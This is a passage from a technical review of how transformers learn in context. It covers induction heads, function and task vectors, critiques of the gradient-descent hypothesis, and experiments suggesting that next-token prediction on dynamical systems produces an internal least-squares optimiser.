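$$k_j\leftarrow\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models also acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The team did not report this test for its largest models and presented its claim about them as a hypothesis.

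Later theory has helped explain why training finds this circuit so reliably. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified two-layer transformer. It proves that the model's weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training, and finds that three of these dimensions account for the induction head. The time the induction head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length.

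An induction head copies from the examples without fitting any parameters to them. Olsson and colleagues suggest that it can match similar patterns as well as identical ones. That would make it a kind of nearest-neighbour method, which becomes less accurate than least squares as the number of input dimensions grows. This fits the view that prompts trigger patterns learned in training, but the pattern here is a general rule for copying, and the content it copies can be entirely new.

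### Function vectors and task vectors

Copying cannot explain the answer "tree", because the word does not appear in the prompt. In 2023 two teams found a mechanism that looks much more like task selection. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first recorded each attention head's average output on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving antonyms. They then shuffled the labels so the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. A few heads did much more than the rest to restore the correct answer. The function vector for the task is the sum of those heads' average outputs.

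In GPT-J, ten attention heads out of 448 were enough to build the function vector. Without examples, the model answered 5.5% of queries correctly across six tasks. Adding the vector about a third of the way through the network raised this to 57.5%. These figures cover only queries that GPT-J could answer after ten ordinary examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector triggers. Adding the vector in late layers did not work, which suggests that later computation has to turn it into an answer.

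Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took a vector from the end of a prompt that contained examples of a task and a dummy query. They inserted it into a second run that contained only the real query, so the later layers had no access to the examples. Over 18 tasks, this kept about 80 to 90% of ordinary in-context accuracy, while queries alone reached only 10 to 20%. In another test, they gave a model examples of one task and inserted the vector for a different one. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

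These interventions are strong evidence that language models can compress simple examples into a representation of the task. It is less clear whether the models select that representation or construct it. Hendel and colleagues treat the vector as the parameters of a function, $f(x;\theta(S))$, where $S$ is the set of examples and $x$ is the query. In this description, which also fits fast weights, an earlier part of the network learns $\theta$ and a later part applies it. The network is selecting if $\theta$ can only take values that correspond to familiar tasks, but it may be fitting $\theta$ to the examples if $\theta$ can represent new functions.

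*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed when inserting it makes the model perform better than it does with the query alone, and nearly as well as it does with ordinary in-context learning. A vector could pass that test whether the prompt selected a task the model already knew or the model learned the task from the prompt. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations, but calls the mechanism poorly understood.

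### Which heads carry few-shot learning

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Few of the strongest induction heads were also among the strongest function-vector heads, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. Removing induction heads could therefore also remove part of the function-vector mechanism. To separate the two mechanisms, Yin and Steinhardt removed heads of one kind while sparing the strongest heads of the other.

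Few-shot accuracy here means accuracy on a new query after ten examples. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced it about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it much more, and the gap widened with model size. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares a model's loss on early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Much of the apparent disagreement thus came from using "in-context learning" to refer to two different abilities.

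Induction heads remain important for predicting some sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on synthetic token sequences. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. Predicting these sequences depends on patterns in the context, whereas answering a question about a capital city also depends on knowledge from training.

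The two mechanisms may be linked in how they develop. In the training runs that Yin and Steinhardt examined, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found none that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction heads help the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Removing induction heads during training would test this directly.

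*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) complicates the idea that a function vector is a pure representation of a task. The vectors came from four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts demonstrated seven concepts, such as antonyms and past tenses, in open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language and multiple-choice questions. For the same concept, the function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts, and the vectors grouped by format more than by concept.

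The format of the prompts a vector came from affected what the models wrote. Opiełka and colleagues gave one model a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". Adding an antonym vector from English prompts made "sweet" much more likely. The equivalent vector from French prompts raised the probability of the beginnings of French antonyms, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised that of an opening bracket. The researchers also found other attention heads whose outputs represent a concept more consistently across formats. "Concept vectors" built from these heads made "sweet" more likely whichever format they came from, but their effects were weaker overall than those of the original vectors when the source and test prompts shared a format.

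Todd and colleagues found that function vectors still worked in 20 other prompt templates and in ordinary sentences. Those templates varied the prefixes and the separators between inputs and outputs, a smaller change than switching to multiple choice. A prompt therefore seems to select a language and a form of answer along with the task. Format was also important in Min and colleagues' experiments.

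### Unfamiliar functions and other kinds of feedback

The selection view is weakest for functions that a model is unlikely to have seen in training. On this view, if the model has not learned the right task, more examples only make it more confident in the closest task it has learned. Min and colleagues accordingly predicted that in-context learning may fail when training has not already supplied the relation between inputs and labels. This limit does not apply to transformers in general, since those trained by Garg and colleagues did far better on new regression problems than any function stored from training would allow. For language models, the 16-dimensional classification test is some evidence against a strict version of the view, though not very strong. Function vectors are inconclusive because the researchers who discovered them mostly studied tasks such as translation and naming capitals,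 where the model could already know the answers.

Another gap is feedback that is not a demonstration, as when a user says an answer is wrong, or gives it three marks out of ten, without supplying a better one. An induction head then has no correct output to copy, and the experiments on function vectors used prompts made of input-output pairs. Bayesian inference could in principle handle such feedback by calculating how likely the comment would be under each possible task, but Xie and colleagues' theorem covers only prompts made of complete examples.

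### When selection and optimisation are the same computation

Bayesian inference is not an alternative to optimisation in every case. In linear regression with normally distributed weights and noise, the negative logarithm of the posterior probability of the weights $w$ is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i(y_i-w^\top x_i)^2+\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\tau^2$ that of the weights. Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives the objective of ridge regression with penalty $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$, the same penalty that matched the transformers of Akyürek and colleagues. The most probable weights are also the average weights under the posterior, so a network that minimises this objective makes the Bayesian prediction. For the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) with $\lambda=1$, both descriptions give a weight of $10/6\approx1.67$. A network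 could reach it by gradient descent, by Newton's method or by a formula.

The substantive disagreement is about what the network can infer from a prompt. It may select a task from a limited set or estimate the parameters of a function it was not trained on. Which it does may depend on how diverse its training tasks were.

Behaviour alone often fits both accounts. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions, but never on a prompt that switched between them. When tested on prompts that switched from linear to quadratic, the models predicted the quadratic function less accurately the more linear examples came first, and additional quadratic examples improved the predictions by diminishing amounts. A network that chooses between the two types by Bayes' rule would make this kind of error, because it would count the early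 examples as evidence for the linear type, but so would a network that fits one function to the whole prompt by least squares.

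## The case that results on simple tasks do not carry over to language modelling

The regression results could all be correct and none of them apply to language models. A regression prompt contains one clearly marked problem, of a kind the network has trained on millions of times. Ordinary text rarely contains such a problem, and each difference from the regression setting could change what a network learns.

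### How regression prompts differ from text

| | Regression experiments | Language modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The task family used in the test | Mixed text |
| Format | Input-label pairs in fixed positions | No marked inputs or labels |
| Examples | Independent of each other | Ordered and dependent |
| Outputs and loss | Real numbers, squared error | Tokens, cross-entropy |
| Hidden pattern | One function per prompt | Many, nested and changing |
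| Useful prior knowledge | Very little | A great deal |

Supervised-prompt experiments test a network on the same family of problems it trained on. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that such training changes the network as well as the task. A network that has only processed pairs followed by a query can build that layout and the statistics of the task into its weights. For example, the single-layer network of von Oswald and colleagues learned a step size that suited only the range of inputs used in training. Von Oswald and colleagues also computed the loss only on the last label of each prompt, so the network could lower it only by predicting that label better. In language modelling, every token counts towards the loss, and a network can lower it by learning grammar, facts and style without fitting a function to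 examples.

The format matters because a gradient step requires each input to be paired with its label. Von Oswald and colleagues' networks learned to pair them by copying, but in those prompts the label always came straight after its input. Even then, the researchers could not train the network with linear attention alone and had to put the softmax back into the first layer. In a novel, an "input" might be a word or a whole paragraph, and its "label" might come pages later, so the network would have to identify what counts as an example before it could fit anything.

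A least-squares fit adds up one term per example, so shuffling the examples does not change it. This is ideal when the examples are independent. But word order carries much of the meaning of a text, so a method that ignored order would predict text badly.

The loss affects how hard the gradient is to compute. For squared error, each example contributes $(Wx_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top$, which takes only multiplication and addition. Language models minimise cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct token, and there the contribution is

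$$\big(\mathrm{softmax}(Wx_i)-e_{y_i}\big)\,x_i^\top$$

where $e_{y_i}$ has a one for the correct token and zeros elsewhere. If $W$ starts at zero, every token has the same probability and the first step is as easy as before. From the second step on, the network needs a fresh set of probabilities for each example, and linear attention cannot compute them by itself. Feed-forward layers can help, as Giannou and colleagues proved for logistic regression. But cross-entropy has no general formula for the best $W$, as squared error does.

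Each regression prompt also uses a single hidden function throughout. The list of French words and their translations contains several patterns at once, including its layout, the pair of languages and the meanings of the words. If someone pastes the list into an email, the surrounding text follows other patterns, which resume when the list ends. A single fit to the whole context would blend these patterns, much as earlier linear examples worsened the predictions of Rød and colleagues' transformers on later quadratic ones.

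Prior knowledge may be the most important difference. Researchers draw the hidden regression weights at random around zero, so the network's best guess before the first example is zero, and everything else must come from the prompt. A critic of the gradient-descent hypothesis, writing on an online forum, contrasts this with a prompt that lists capital cities. A language model has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany, but it needs the examples to predict whether the text after "What is the capital of Germany?" will be an answer, another quiz question or a rude remark. It is far from obvious what numerical problem a gradient step would solve in this case.

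These differences are reasons to doubt that the results carry over, but they do not show that language models lack internal optimisers. The greater variety of language data may even make such optimisers more likely, since more varied training data favours internal search in the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues. To get closer to language modelling, researchers have since studied next-token prediction on synthetic sequences.

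### Two hypotheses

Shen and colleagues separate two claims that are easy to run together. One is that in-context learning is algorithmically equivalent to gradient descent in any transformer pretrained on unlabelled data, for any well-defined task. The other is that for a given task some transformer weights exist that make the two equivalent. Let $E(\theta,f)$ mean that a transformer with weights $\theta$ learns task $f$ from a prompt as gradient descent would. Then the claims are

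$$\text{Hypothesis 1:}\quad \forall\,\theta\in\Theta_{\text{pretrained}}\ \ \forall f:\ E(\theta,f)$$

$$\text{Hypothesis 2:}\quad \forall f\ \ \exists\,\theta:\ E(\theta,f)$$

Under Hypothesis 2, a researcher may choose different weights for each task, whereas under Hypothesis 1, training on text has already fixed the weights. Weights that perform gradient descent on linear regression confirm one instance of Hypothesis 2. They do not show which weights training on text produces, because the same architecture can also copy, look up stored facts or output nonsense. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of language models applied to structured data, identifies the gap between what transformers can represent and what they can efficiently learn as the point where current theory is incomplete.

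However, Shen and colleagues slightly understate the evidence. They write that the regression papers give no method for reaching the constructed weights by training, but von Oswald and colleagues did reach them by ordinary training for a single linear-attention layer, so the evidence goes beyond showing that such weights exist.

Hypothesis 1 is also easy to refute, because a single pretrained model that learns a single task in some other way would be a counterexample. Shen and colleagues concede that it may be too strong and that a more reasonable version might restrict the tasks or the number of examples. Their measurements on LLaMA-7B, an early open language model from Meta, are mainly evidence against the universal claim. A model that uses gradient descent for some prompts and not for others seems at least as plausible as one that always or never uses it.

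### Do the constructed weights look like real ones?

Shen and colleagues also object to the constructions, first because they contain so many zeros. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the key and query matrices have ones for the input coordinates and zeros everywhere else. If inputs and labels each have 4,096 dimensions, the size of LLaMA's token vectors, only 4,096 of each matrix's roughly 67 million entries are not zero, so more than 99.99% are. Shen and colleagues found that very small weights make up a far smaller share of LLaMA and GPT-J.

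But the zeros depend on the choice of coordinates. Take a token with one input coordinate and one label coordinate. The constructed key matrix keeps the first and discards the second. If the network stores the same two numbers in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same operation has no zeros at all:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

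*SliceGPT* (2024) proves that a transformer with LLaMA's type of normalisation gives exactly the same output after any such rotation, provided all its weights rotate together. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that LayerNorm, the type in GPT-J, treats one direction differently, but *SliceGPT* also describes how to convert LayerNorm networks to LLaMA's type. The matrices within each attention head can also vary. Von Oswald and colleagues note that only the products of these matrices have to match the construction, and *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows that a head's output depends on its value and output matrices only through their product.

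*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports that real networks develop preferred coordinates, an effect that earlier work attributes to Adam, the variant of gradient descent usually used to train language models. But there is no particular reason for those coordinates to keep inputs apart from labels, as the regression prompts do by design. A layer in a language model also performs other computations, and the weights for those would fill in many of the zeros.

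A better test would look for properties that rotation cannot change. The construction for plain gradient descent has two that counting small weights does not test for: the product $W_K^\top W_Q$ is symmetric, and it gives equal weight to every input direction.

### A step size that depends on the number of examples

The next objection is that the construction stores the factor $\eta/N$ in a fixed matrix, although $N$, the number of examples, varies from prompt to prompt. With no examples, the factor becomes infinite.

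The infinity is an artefact of averaging the loss. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) writes the same layer as a plain sum with a fixed multiplier, so with no examples the sum is zero and the layer does nothing. But the dependence on $N$ is a real defect. Suppose every input is 1 or −1, the labels follow $y=wx$, and the multiplier is 0.1. One step from zero on ten examples gives the correct weight, $0.1\times10\times w=w$, but with 20 examples the same layer gives $2w$.

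Softmax attention largely avoids this because its weights always add up to one. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained single softmax layers on regression and found that the heads divided into two groups with opposite signs. For a head that responds weakly to the query $q$, with strength $\varepsilon$, the attention weight on example $i$ out of $L$ is roughly

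$$\frac1L\Big(1\pm\varepsilon\,(x_i-\bar x)^\top q\Big)$$

where $\bar x$ is the average input and the sign depends on the group. Subtracting the output of a negative head from that of a positive one cancels the constant part and leaves

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{L}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)^\top q$$

This is a gradient step from zero on inputs with their average removed, and the division by $L$ comes from the softmax. The trained layers worked on prompts longer than those in training, whereas linear attention struggled. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) had already proved a bound on softmax attention's error at new prompt lengths. The objection therefore applies to the linear layer, but only weakly to the softmax attention that most language models use.

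### Weights that change while the ability stays

Shen and colleagues' third objection is based on tests of GPT-J. They tested versions of the model saved between training steps 310,000 and 380,000 on four datasets, with eight examples per prompt. The key, query and value weights kept changing, but accuracy stayed almost the same. They conclude that a whole family of weight settings can produce in-context learning, so showing that one setting performs gradient descent is not enough.

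The conclusion is right, but it does not count against gradient descent, which many different settings of the weights can also implement. Rotations, rescalings and different step sizes all change the weights without changing the kind of algorithm. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that different checkpoints of one training run compute the same function up to a rotation, but this hypothesis has been tested only on models of up to 70 million parameters. Shen and colleagues averaged the change over whole matrices, so much of it could also be in weights unrelated to learning from examples. Their checkpoints cover only one late stretch of training, so they cannot show how the ability arose.

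### An objection that survives a change of coordinates

The argument from order is harder to answer. Shen and colleagues point out that if in-context learning is equivalent to some algorithm, reordering the examples must affect both in the same way. But reordering changes a language model's outputs and has no effect on a gradient step on the average loss. Rotating the weights cannot remove this difference, because it leaves every output unchanged.

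This rules out exact gradient descent on the whole set of examples, but not every variant of it. In most language models a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the first layer corrects the label of an early example using less information than it has for a later one. With that restriction, a starting weight of 0 and $\eta/N=0.05$, two layers of the construction reach a weight of 1.255 for the examples (1, 2) and (2, 6), and 1.245 for the same examples in reverse order. Akyürek and colleagues' construction, which processes examples one at a time, also allows for order effects, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. Measurements are therefore needed to determine whether the order effects in language models are too large for any such variant to produce.

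### How far the linear results reach

The forum critic's other main objection is that one gradient step on a linear model is itself a linear operation, so it is unsurprising that a linear layer can represent it. This understates the result, because although the layer is linear in the query, it multiplies the examples' inputs by their labels, and training had to find the right product. His warning against assuming that softmax networks behave the same way is better supported, since the match with gradient descent weakened when von Oswald and colleagues restored the softmax.

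On regression, later theory has reduced that worry. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) proves that, with long enough prompts, a softmax layer trained on linear regression gets arbitrarily close to the best possible error, which linear attention reaches with infinitely long prompts. But the two kinds of attention can still differ greatly in what they learn from text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested how well language models retrieve information from a context padded with background text. With 2,000 tokens of padding, the best linear model with 8 billion parameters scored 68.2%, while both transformers of that size stayed above 97%, though the paper allows that much longer training might close this gap.

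The critic objects most strongly to a paper by Dai and colleagues (2023), which Shen and colleagues cite as an example of Hypothesis 1. The paper describes attention in GPT models as gradient descent because attention and a gradient update can take the same algebraic form. Linear attention builds the matrix $\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$ from the prompt, and one can always call this matrix an update to some weights $W$. It is also a true gradient step on the loss $-\sum_i v_i^\top Wk_i$. But the same is true of every linear-attention layer, including one with random weights. The description is informative only if the loss measures error on the task in the prompt, as the squared error did in the regression experiments.

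Johannes von Oswald, the regression paper's first author, agreed in an online discussion that his team had explained the inner workings only of transformers built entirely from attention layers. He said he tried to claim this only for the simple problems they had studied. He was already working on experiments with language and looking for a way to test the hypothesis in pretrained models.

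## Does next-token prediction produce an internal optimiser?

Next-token prediction can produce an internal optimiser, at least when each sequence follows its own hidden rule. The main evidence comes from *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, in which von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from simulated dynamical systems, without regression prompts. The evidence for text in this section is less direct because it comes from language models with a least-squares solver built in by hand. These models can show that such a solver is useful, but not that ordinary training would create one.

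### Sequences with a new rule each time

A dynamical system has a state, here a list of numbers, that changes by the same rule at every step. Von Oswald and colleagues generated their sequences with

$$h_{t+1}=W f(h_t)+\text{noise},\qquad s_t=C h_t+\text{noise}$$

where $h_t$ is the state and $s_t$ is the observation that the transformer receives. They used three kinds of system. In the simplest, $f$ does nothing and the transformer receives the whole state. In partly observed systems, $C$ passes on fewer numbers than the state contains. In nonlinear systems, $f$ is a small neural network with random weights.

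The matrix $W$ was a random rotation, sometimes combined with a reflection, so the states neither shrank to zero nor grew without limit. Each sequence had a new $W$, so a transformer could not store the right one in its weights. To predict well, the transformer had to infer $W$ from the sequence so far. The loss counted every observation, and nothing in the data marked some observations as inputs and others as labels.

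On the team's hypothesis, the transformer treats each pair of neighbouring observations as a training example and fits the temporary linear model $\Phi$ to these pairs. For deeper networks, the mesa-objective is the squared error $L_t(\Phi)$ plus a ridge penalty:

$$\bar L_t(\Phi)=L_t(\Phi)+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert\Phi\rVert^2$$

The transformer then predicts $\Phi s_t$. Almost every observation is both the label for the previous one and the input for the next.

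### Binding neighbours into training pairs

A gradient step needs each input and its label at the same position, so if the hypothesis is right, an early layer should copy the previous observation into the current position. Von Oswald and colleagues call this token binding.

In standard softmax transformers with seven layers, a linear probe could recover observation 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's output at step 50. The probe's error rose quickly for observations further back. The first layer attended to the current and previous positions, whatever the sequence contained.

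Partly observed systems need a longer memory. Suppose a point moves around a circle by the same angle $\theta$ at each step, and only its horizontal position is visible. One position does not reveal which way the point is moving, but two are enough:

$$s_{t+1}=2\cos\theta\; s_t-s_{t-1}$$

The rule is again linear if the input contains the last two observations. In general, a noiseless system with $n_h$ numbers in its state and $n_s$ visible at a time needs $k$ observations, where $kn_s\ge n_h$. The transformers trained on partly observed systems kept more of the past. At step 50, probes of the first layer could recover the previous four observations with low error.

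For nonlinear systems, the transformer also has to transform the observations before a linear fit can work. Probes could recover $f(h_t)$ from the early feed-forward layers, and the binding step came afterwards. This resembles the earlier sine-wave experiment, in which a feed-forward layer supplied features for a linear model. Here, though, next-token prediction alone produced this division of work between layers.

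Token binding, which combines neighbouring tokens into pairs, is also the first step of an induction head. When induction heads form early in a language model's training, this step may be preparing data for an optimiser, as von Oswald and colleagues suggest, or it may just be part of a circuit that copies earlier tokens. The two explanations differ only in what the next layers do with the pairs.

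### How later layers fit the model

Plain gradient steps do not stack well in this setting. Because a token can attend only to earlier tokens, the resulting algorithm is biased and slower than ordinary gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed a different use of the layers. With $S=\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}s_is_i^\top$, the prediction that minimises the mesa-objective is

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}s_{i+1}s_i^\top\Big)\Big(S+\tfrac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1}s_t$$

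The first bracket is an ordinary linear-attention matrix. If earlier layers can replace $s_t$ with $(S+\tfrac1\lambda I)^{-1}s_t$, one more linear-attention layer gives the exact answer. They can approach this vector by repeating

$$\tilde s^{(k+1)}=s_t+\Big(I-S-\tfrac1\lambda I\Big)\tilde s^{(k)}$$

starting from $\tilde s^{(0)}=s_t$. Multiplying by $S$ is itself a linear-attention operation, so each repetition takes one layer. With a single dimension, $s_t=1$ and $S+1/\lambda=0.5$, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and they converge to the correct value of 2. (The iteration converges only if the data have a suitable scale. The full construction adds an adjustable step size and a momentum term, which speed it up.)

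These layers improve the conditioning of the problem by evening out the curvature of the loss across directions, as GD++ does. A single gradient step is then enough.

### Four kinds of evidence

The weights give the clearest evidence, but only for a single layer. When von Oswald and colleagues gave one linear-attention layer ready-made pairs of neighbouring observations, training produced almost exactly the weights that implement one step of gradient descent. The match became perfect once they fitted the step size and the starting weights of the temporary model that the step updates. Faint extra structure in the matrices corresponded to a mesa-objective slightly different from the loss the researchers had written down.

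With six linear-attention layers, the trained weights were still very regular. The team could replace each head's 3,200 parameters with 16 numbers, and averaging the compressed weights with the trained ones barely reduced accuracy. But they could not show that those 16 numbers implement the construction above. The compression shows that the network runs a simple algorithm but not which one, so they had to use less direct evidence to identify it.

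The networks' errors also followed the theory. Softmax transformers with three and seven layers improved over the length of a sequence in almost the same way as three and seven steps of the proposed optimiser. The agreement is more impressive because the team had tuned the optimiser's settings for the lowest error, not to imitate the transformers. It is also more informative for the three-layer network, since any good method will resemble least squares once it is close to the best possible error. On partly observed and nonlinear systems, the optimiser matched the seven-layer transformers only if it was given suitable features, namely several past observations or the true $f(s_t)$.

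Linear probes tested for two quantities inside the networks, the next observation and the preconditioned input $(S+\tfrac1\lambda I)^{-1}s_t$. If a network gradually improves a prediction, the next observation should become easier to recover from layer to layer. Both quantities became easier to recover with depth and context length, in linear networks and in full transformers. The result for the preconditioned input is more informative because the networks were not trained to output that vector, though they may still not use it.

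The fourth kind of evidence comes from changing the trained network. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear-attention layer trained to imitate its outputs. When the observations had enough dimensions, only replacing the first layer affected the error much. The first layer needs the softmax for sharp copying, and the others seem to use attention in a nearly linear way, as the proposed optimiser would. This result rules out a large class of explanations in which the later layers pick out single matching tokens, though a linear layer could be doing many other things too.

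In a control experiment, every sequence had the same $W$ and only the starting state differed. The signs of an optimiser disappeared. A single linear-attention layer did far better than one gradient step, its weights were less structured, and probes for the preconditioned input barely improved with depth. The transformers had learned $W$ itself and could predict accurately almost from the start of a sequence. This makes the earlier results more convincing, because it shows that the tests do not detect an optimiser in every trained transformer. It also shows that next-token prediction does not produce an optimiser when a fixed rule in the weights works better. Text contains both regularities that are much the same in every document, such as English grammar, and regularities that vary between documents, such as the names of a story's characters.

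### Copying and fitting in high dimensions

The main competing explanation for the later layers is that they complete an induction head. For continuous data, an induction head compares the current observation with earlier ones and averages what followed them:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\mathrm{softmax}(\beta\, s_i^\top s_t)\,s_{i+1}$$

With a large $\beta$, the most similar past observation gets nearly all the weight, so the head in effect copies its successor.

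Copying what followed the closest past observation works badly when there are many dimensions, because even the closest observation is usually not close. Among 40 random directions in 10-dimensional space, the best match with a new direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. Among 400 random directions in 100 dimensions, it is only about 0.3. Rotations preserve angles, so in the linear systems the copied successor is as far from the correct prediction as the matched observation is from the current one, apart from noise. To keep the match equally good, the number of examples would have to grow exponentially with the dimension.

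Least squares combines all the examples to estimate $W$, so it does not need a close match. Von Oswald and colleagues compared the two methods while keeping the number of observations per dimension constant. The error of least squares depended only weakly on the dimension, while the error of the induction-head method grew with it, even with the best $\beta$. Together with the linearised layers, this is good evidence that their transformers did not rely on induction heads for these sequences.

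The comparison is weaker evidence about language, because it involves two ideal algorithms on smooth data in which exact repetition is very rare. Text is made of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and names and phrases recur exactly, so a copying head often finds a perfect match. A network can also get around the problem, as the team mentions, by learning an internal space in which similar contexts lie close together. So an induction head is a poor method for their task but may be a very good one for predicting that "Dursley" follows "Mrs".

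### Using the same optimiser on regression prompts

Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers only on dynamical systems, then tested them on few-shot regression. They drew a new rotation $W$ and presented random inputs, each followed by its label $y_i=Wx_i$, as the sequence $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots$. The error fell as the prompt grew longer, although the transformers had never trained on such prompts. Training on ordinary sequence prediction had given them the ability to learn from labelled examples. The broader hypothesis requires the same to be true of language models.

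Token binding made the method suboptimal for the new task. The first layer binds every pair of neighbouring tokens, so it correctly pairs $x_1$ with $y_1$, but it also treats the label $y_1$ and the next input $x_2$ as a training pair. Those two are unrelated, so about half of the training pairs are meaningless.

These false pairs do lasting damage. Suppose the inputs have mean zero and variance one in every direction. The labels do too, because $W$ is a rotation. With $N$ true pairs and about $N$ false ones, least squares without a penalty gives roughly

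$$\Phi\approx\Big(\sum_i y_ix_i^\top+\sum_i x_{i+1}y_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_ix_i^\top+\sum_i y_iy_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\approx NW\cdot\frac{1}{2N}=\frac{W}{2}$$

The false pairs add nothing to the first bracket on average, but they double the second. A least-squares fit to such a prompt therefore tends towards half the right answer, and a longer prompt does not correct this error.

The false pairs also made the error rise briefly before it fell. Researchers have observed this early rise in language models, and the least-squares method showed it here when given the same mixture of true and false pairs. The team presents this as one cause of the effect. The result is suggestive, but other mechanisms could produce a similar curve in a language model.

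The results improved considerably when the team added a separator after each label, so that the sequence became $x_1,y_1,\text{separator},x_2,\dots$, and trained only the separator's vector. A trained prefix at the start of the prompt seemed to help further with the first few examples. The network could already fit the function, and these additions mainly helped it identify the examples. In a language model, line breaks and labels such as "Q:" and "A:" might have the same effect, though these experiments did not test that. The transformers could also learn a second regression task placed after the first in the same prompt.

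### A condition for gradient descent to emerge

These results are experimental, so they leave open whether training must lead to gradient descent or only happened to do so. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, partly answered this with a proof for a single layer of linear attention. Their sequences follow $x_{t+1}=Wx_t$ without noise. The matrix $W$ is diagonal, with complex entries of absolute value one, so each coordinate rotates at its own speed and keeps its magnitude.

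Their condition concerns the first token. Each of its coordinates must average zero, and must still average zero when multiplied by powers of a few other coordinates. Certain higher moments must also be finite. Independent coordinates with mean zero and finite moments, such as normally distributed ones, satisfy the condition. If it holds, and the weights start in a suitable diagonal form, training converges to a layer that takes exactly one gradient step on the least-squares loss, starting from $\Phi=0$. Earlier theory had described only the best possible weights, without showing that training reaches them, and only for matrices restricted to be diagonal.

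But the resulting layer can be a poor predictor. In a long sequence, a coordinate whose size is $r$ contributes $r^2$ to the average of the squared observations. One gradient step then predicts $\eta r^2$ times the correct next value, where $\eta$ sets the step size. The prediction is right only if $\eta=1/r^2$, yet $r$ differs between coordinates and sequences while $\eta$ is stored in the weights. Training chooses the compromise that minimises $\mathbb{E}\big[r^2(1-\eta r^2)^2\big]$. For normally distributed first tokens with variance $\sigma^2$, this is

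$$\eta=\frac{\mathbb{E}[r^4]}{\mathbb{E}[r^6]}=\frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6}=\frac{1}{5\sigma^2}$$

Since $r^2$ averages $\sigma^2$, the layer predicts on average only a fifth of the correct value, however long the context. Zheng and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. The layer succeeds on more unusual data, such as sequences whose first token has a single non-zero coordinate that is always the same size. With more layers, the conditioning steps described above can adjust to each sequence, so this limit applies to one gradient step, not to internal optimisation as a whole.

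When the condition does not hold, training does not generally lead to plain gradient descent. Zheng and colleagues proved that if the first token's coordinates are always one, training moves away from the gradient-descent weights unless the researchers force the relevant matrices to stay diagonal. In simulations, the matrices became dense, with large values on the diagonal. The team interprets this as a form of preconditioned gradient descent but has not proved it. This interpretation would match Ahn and colleagues' results for regression prompts with unevenly spread inputs.

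The theorem's condition is quite restrictive when applied to language models, because there is no reason to expect the coordinates of a word's vector to be independent with mean zero. The theorem also covers only one linear layer, which is very far from a full transformer. At most, it is a reason to look for some kind of preconditioned method in language models rather than the textbook gradient step.

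### Building the optimiser into a layer

If a transformer needs many layers to approximate least squares, a layer that solves the problem directly should do the same work in one. Von Oswald and colleagues designed the mesa-layer for this purpose. It treats each key $k_i$ as an input and each value $v_i$ as its label, finds

$$\hat\Phi_t=\arg\min_\Phi\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lVert v_i-\Phi k_i\rVert^2+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert\Phi\rVert^2=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t}v_ik_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t}k_ik_i^\top+\tfrac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

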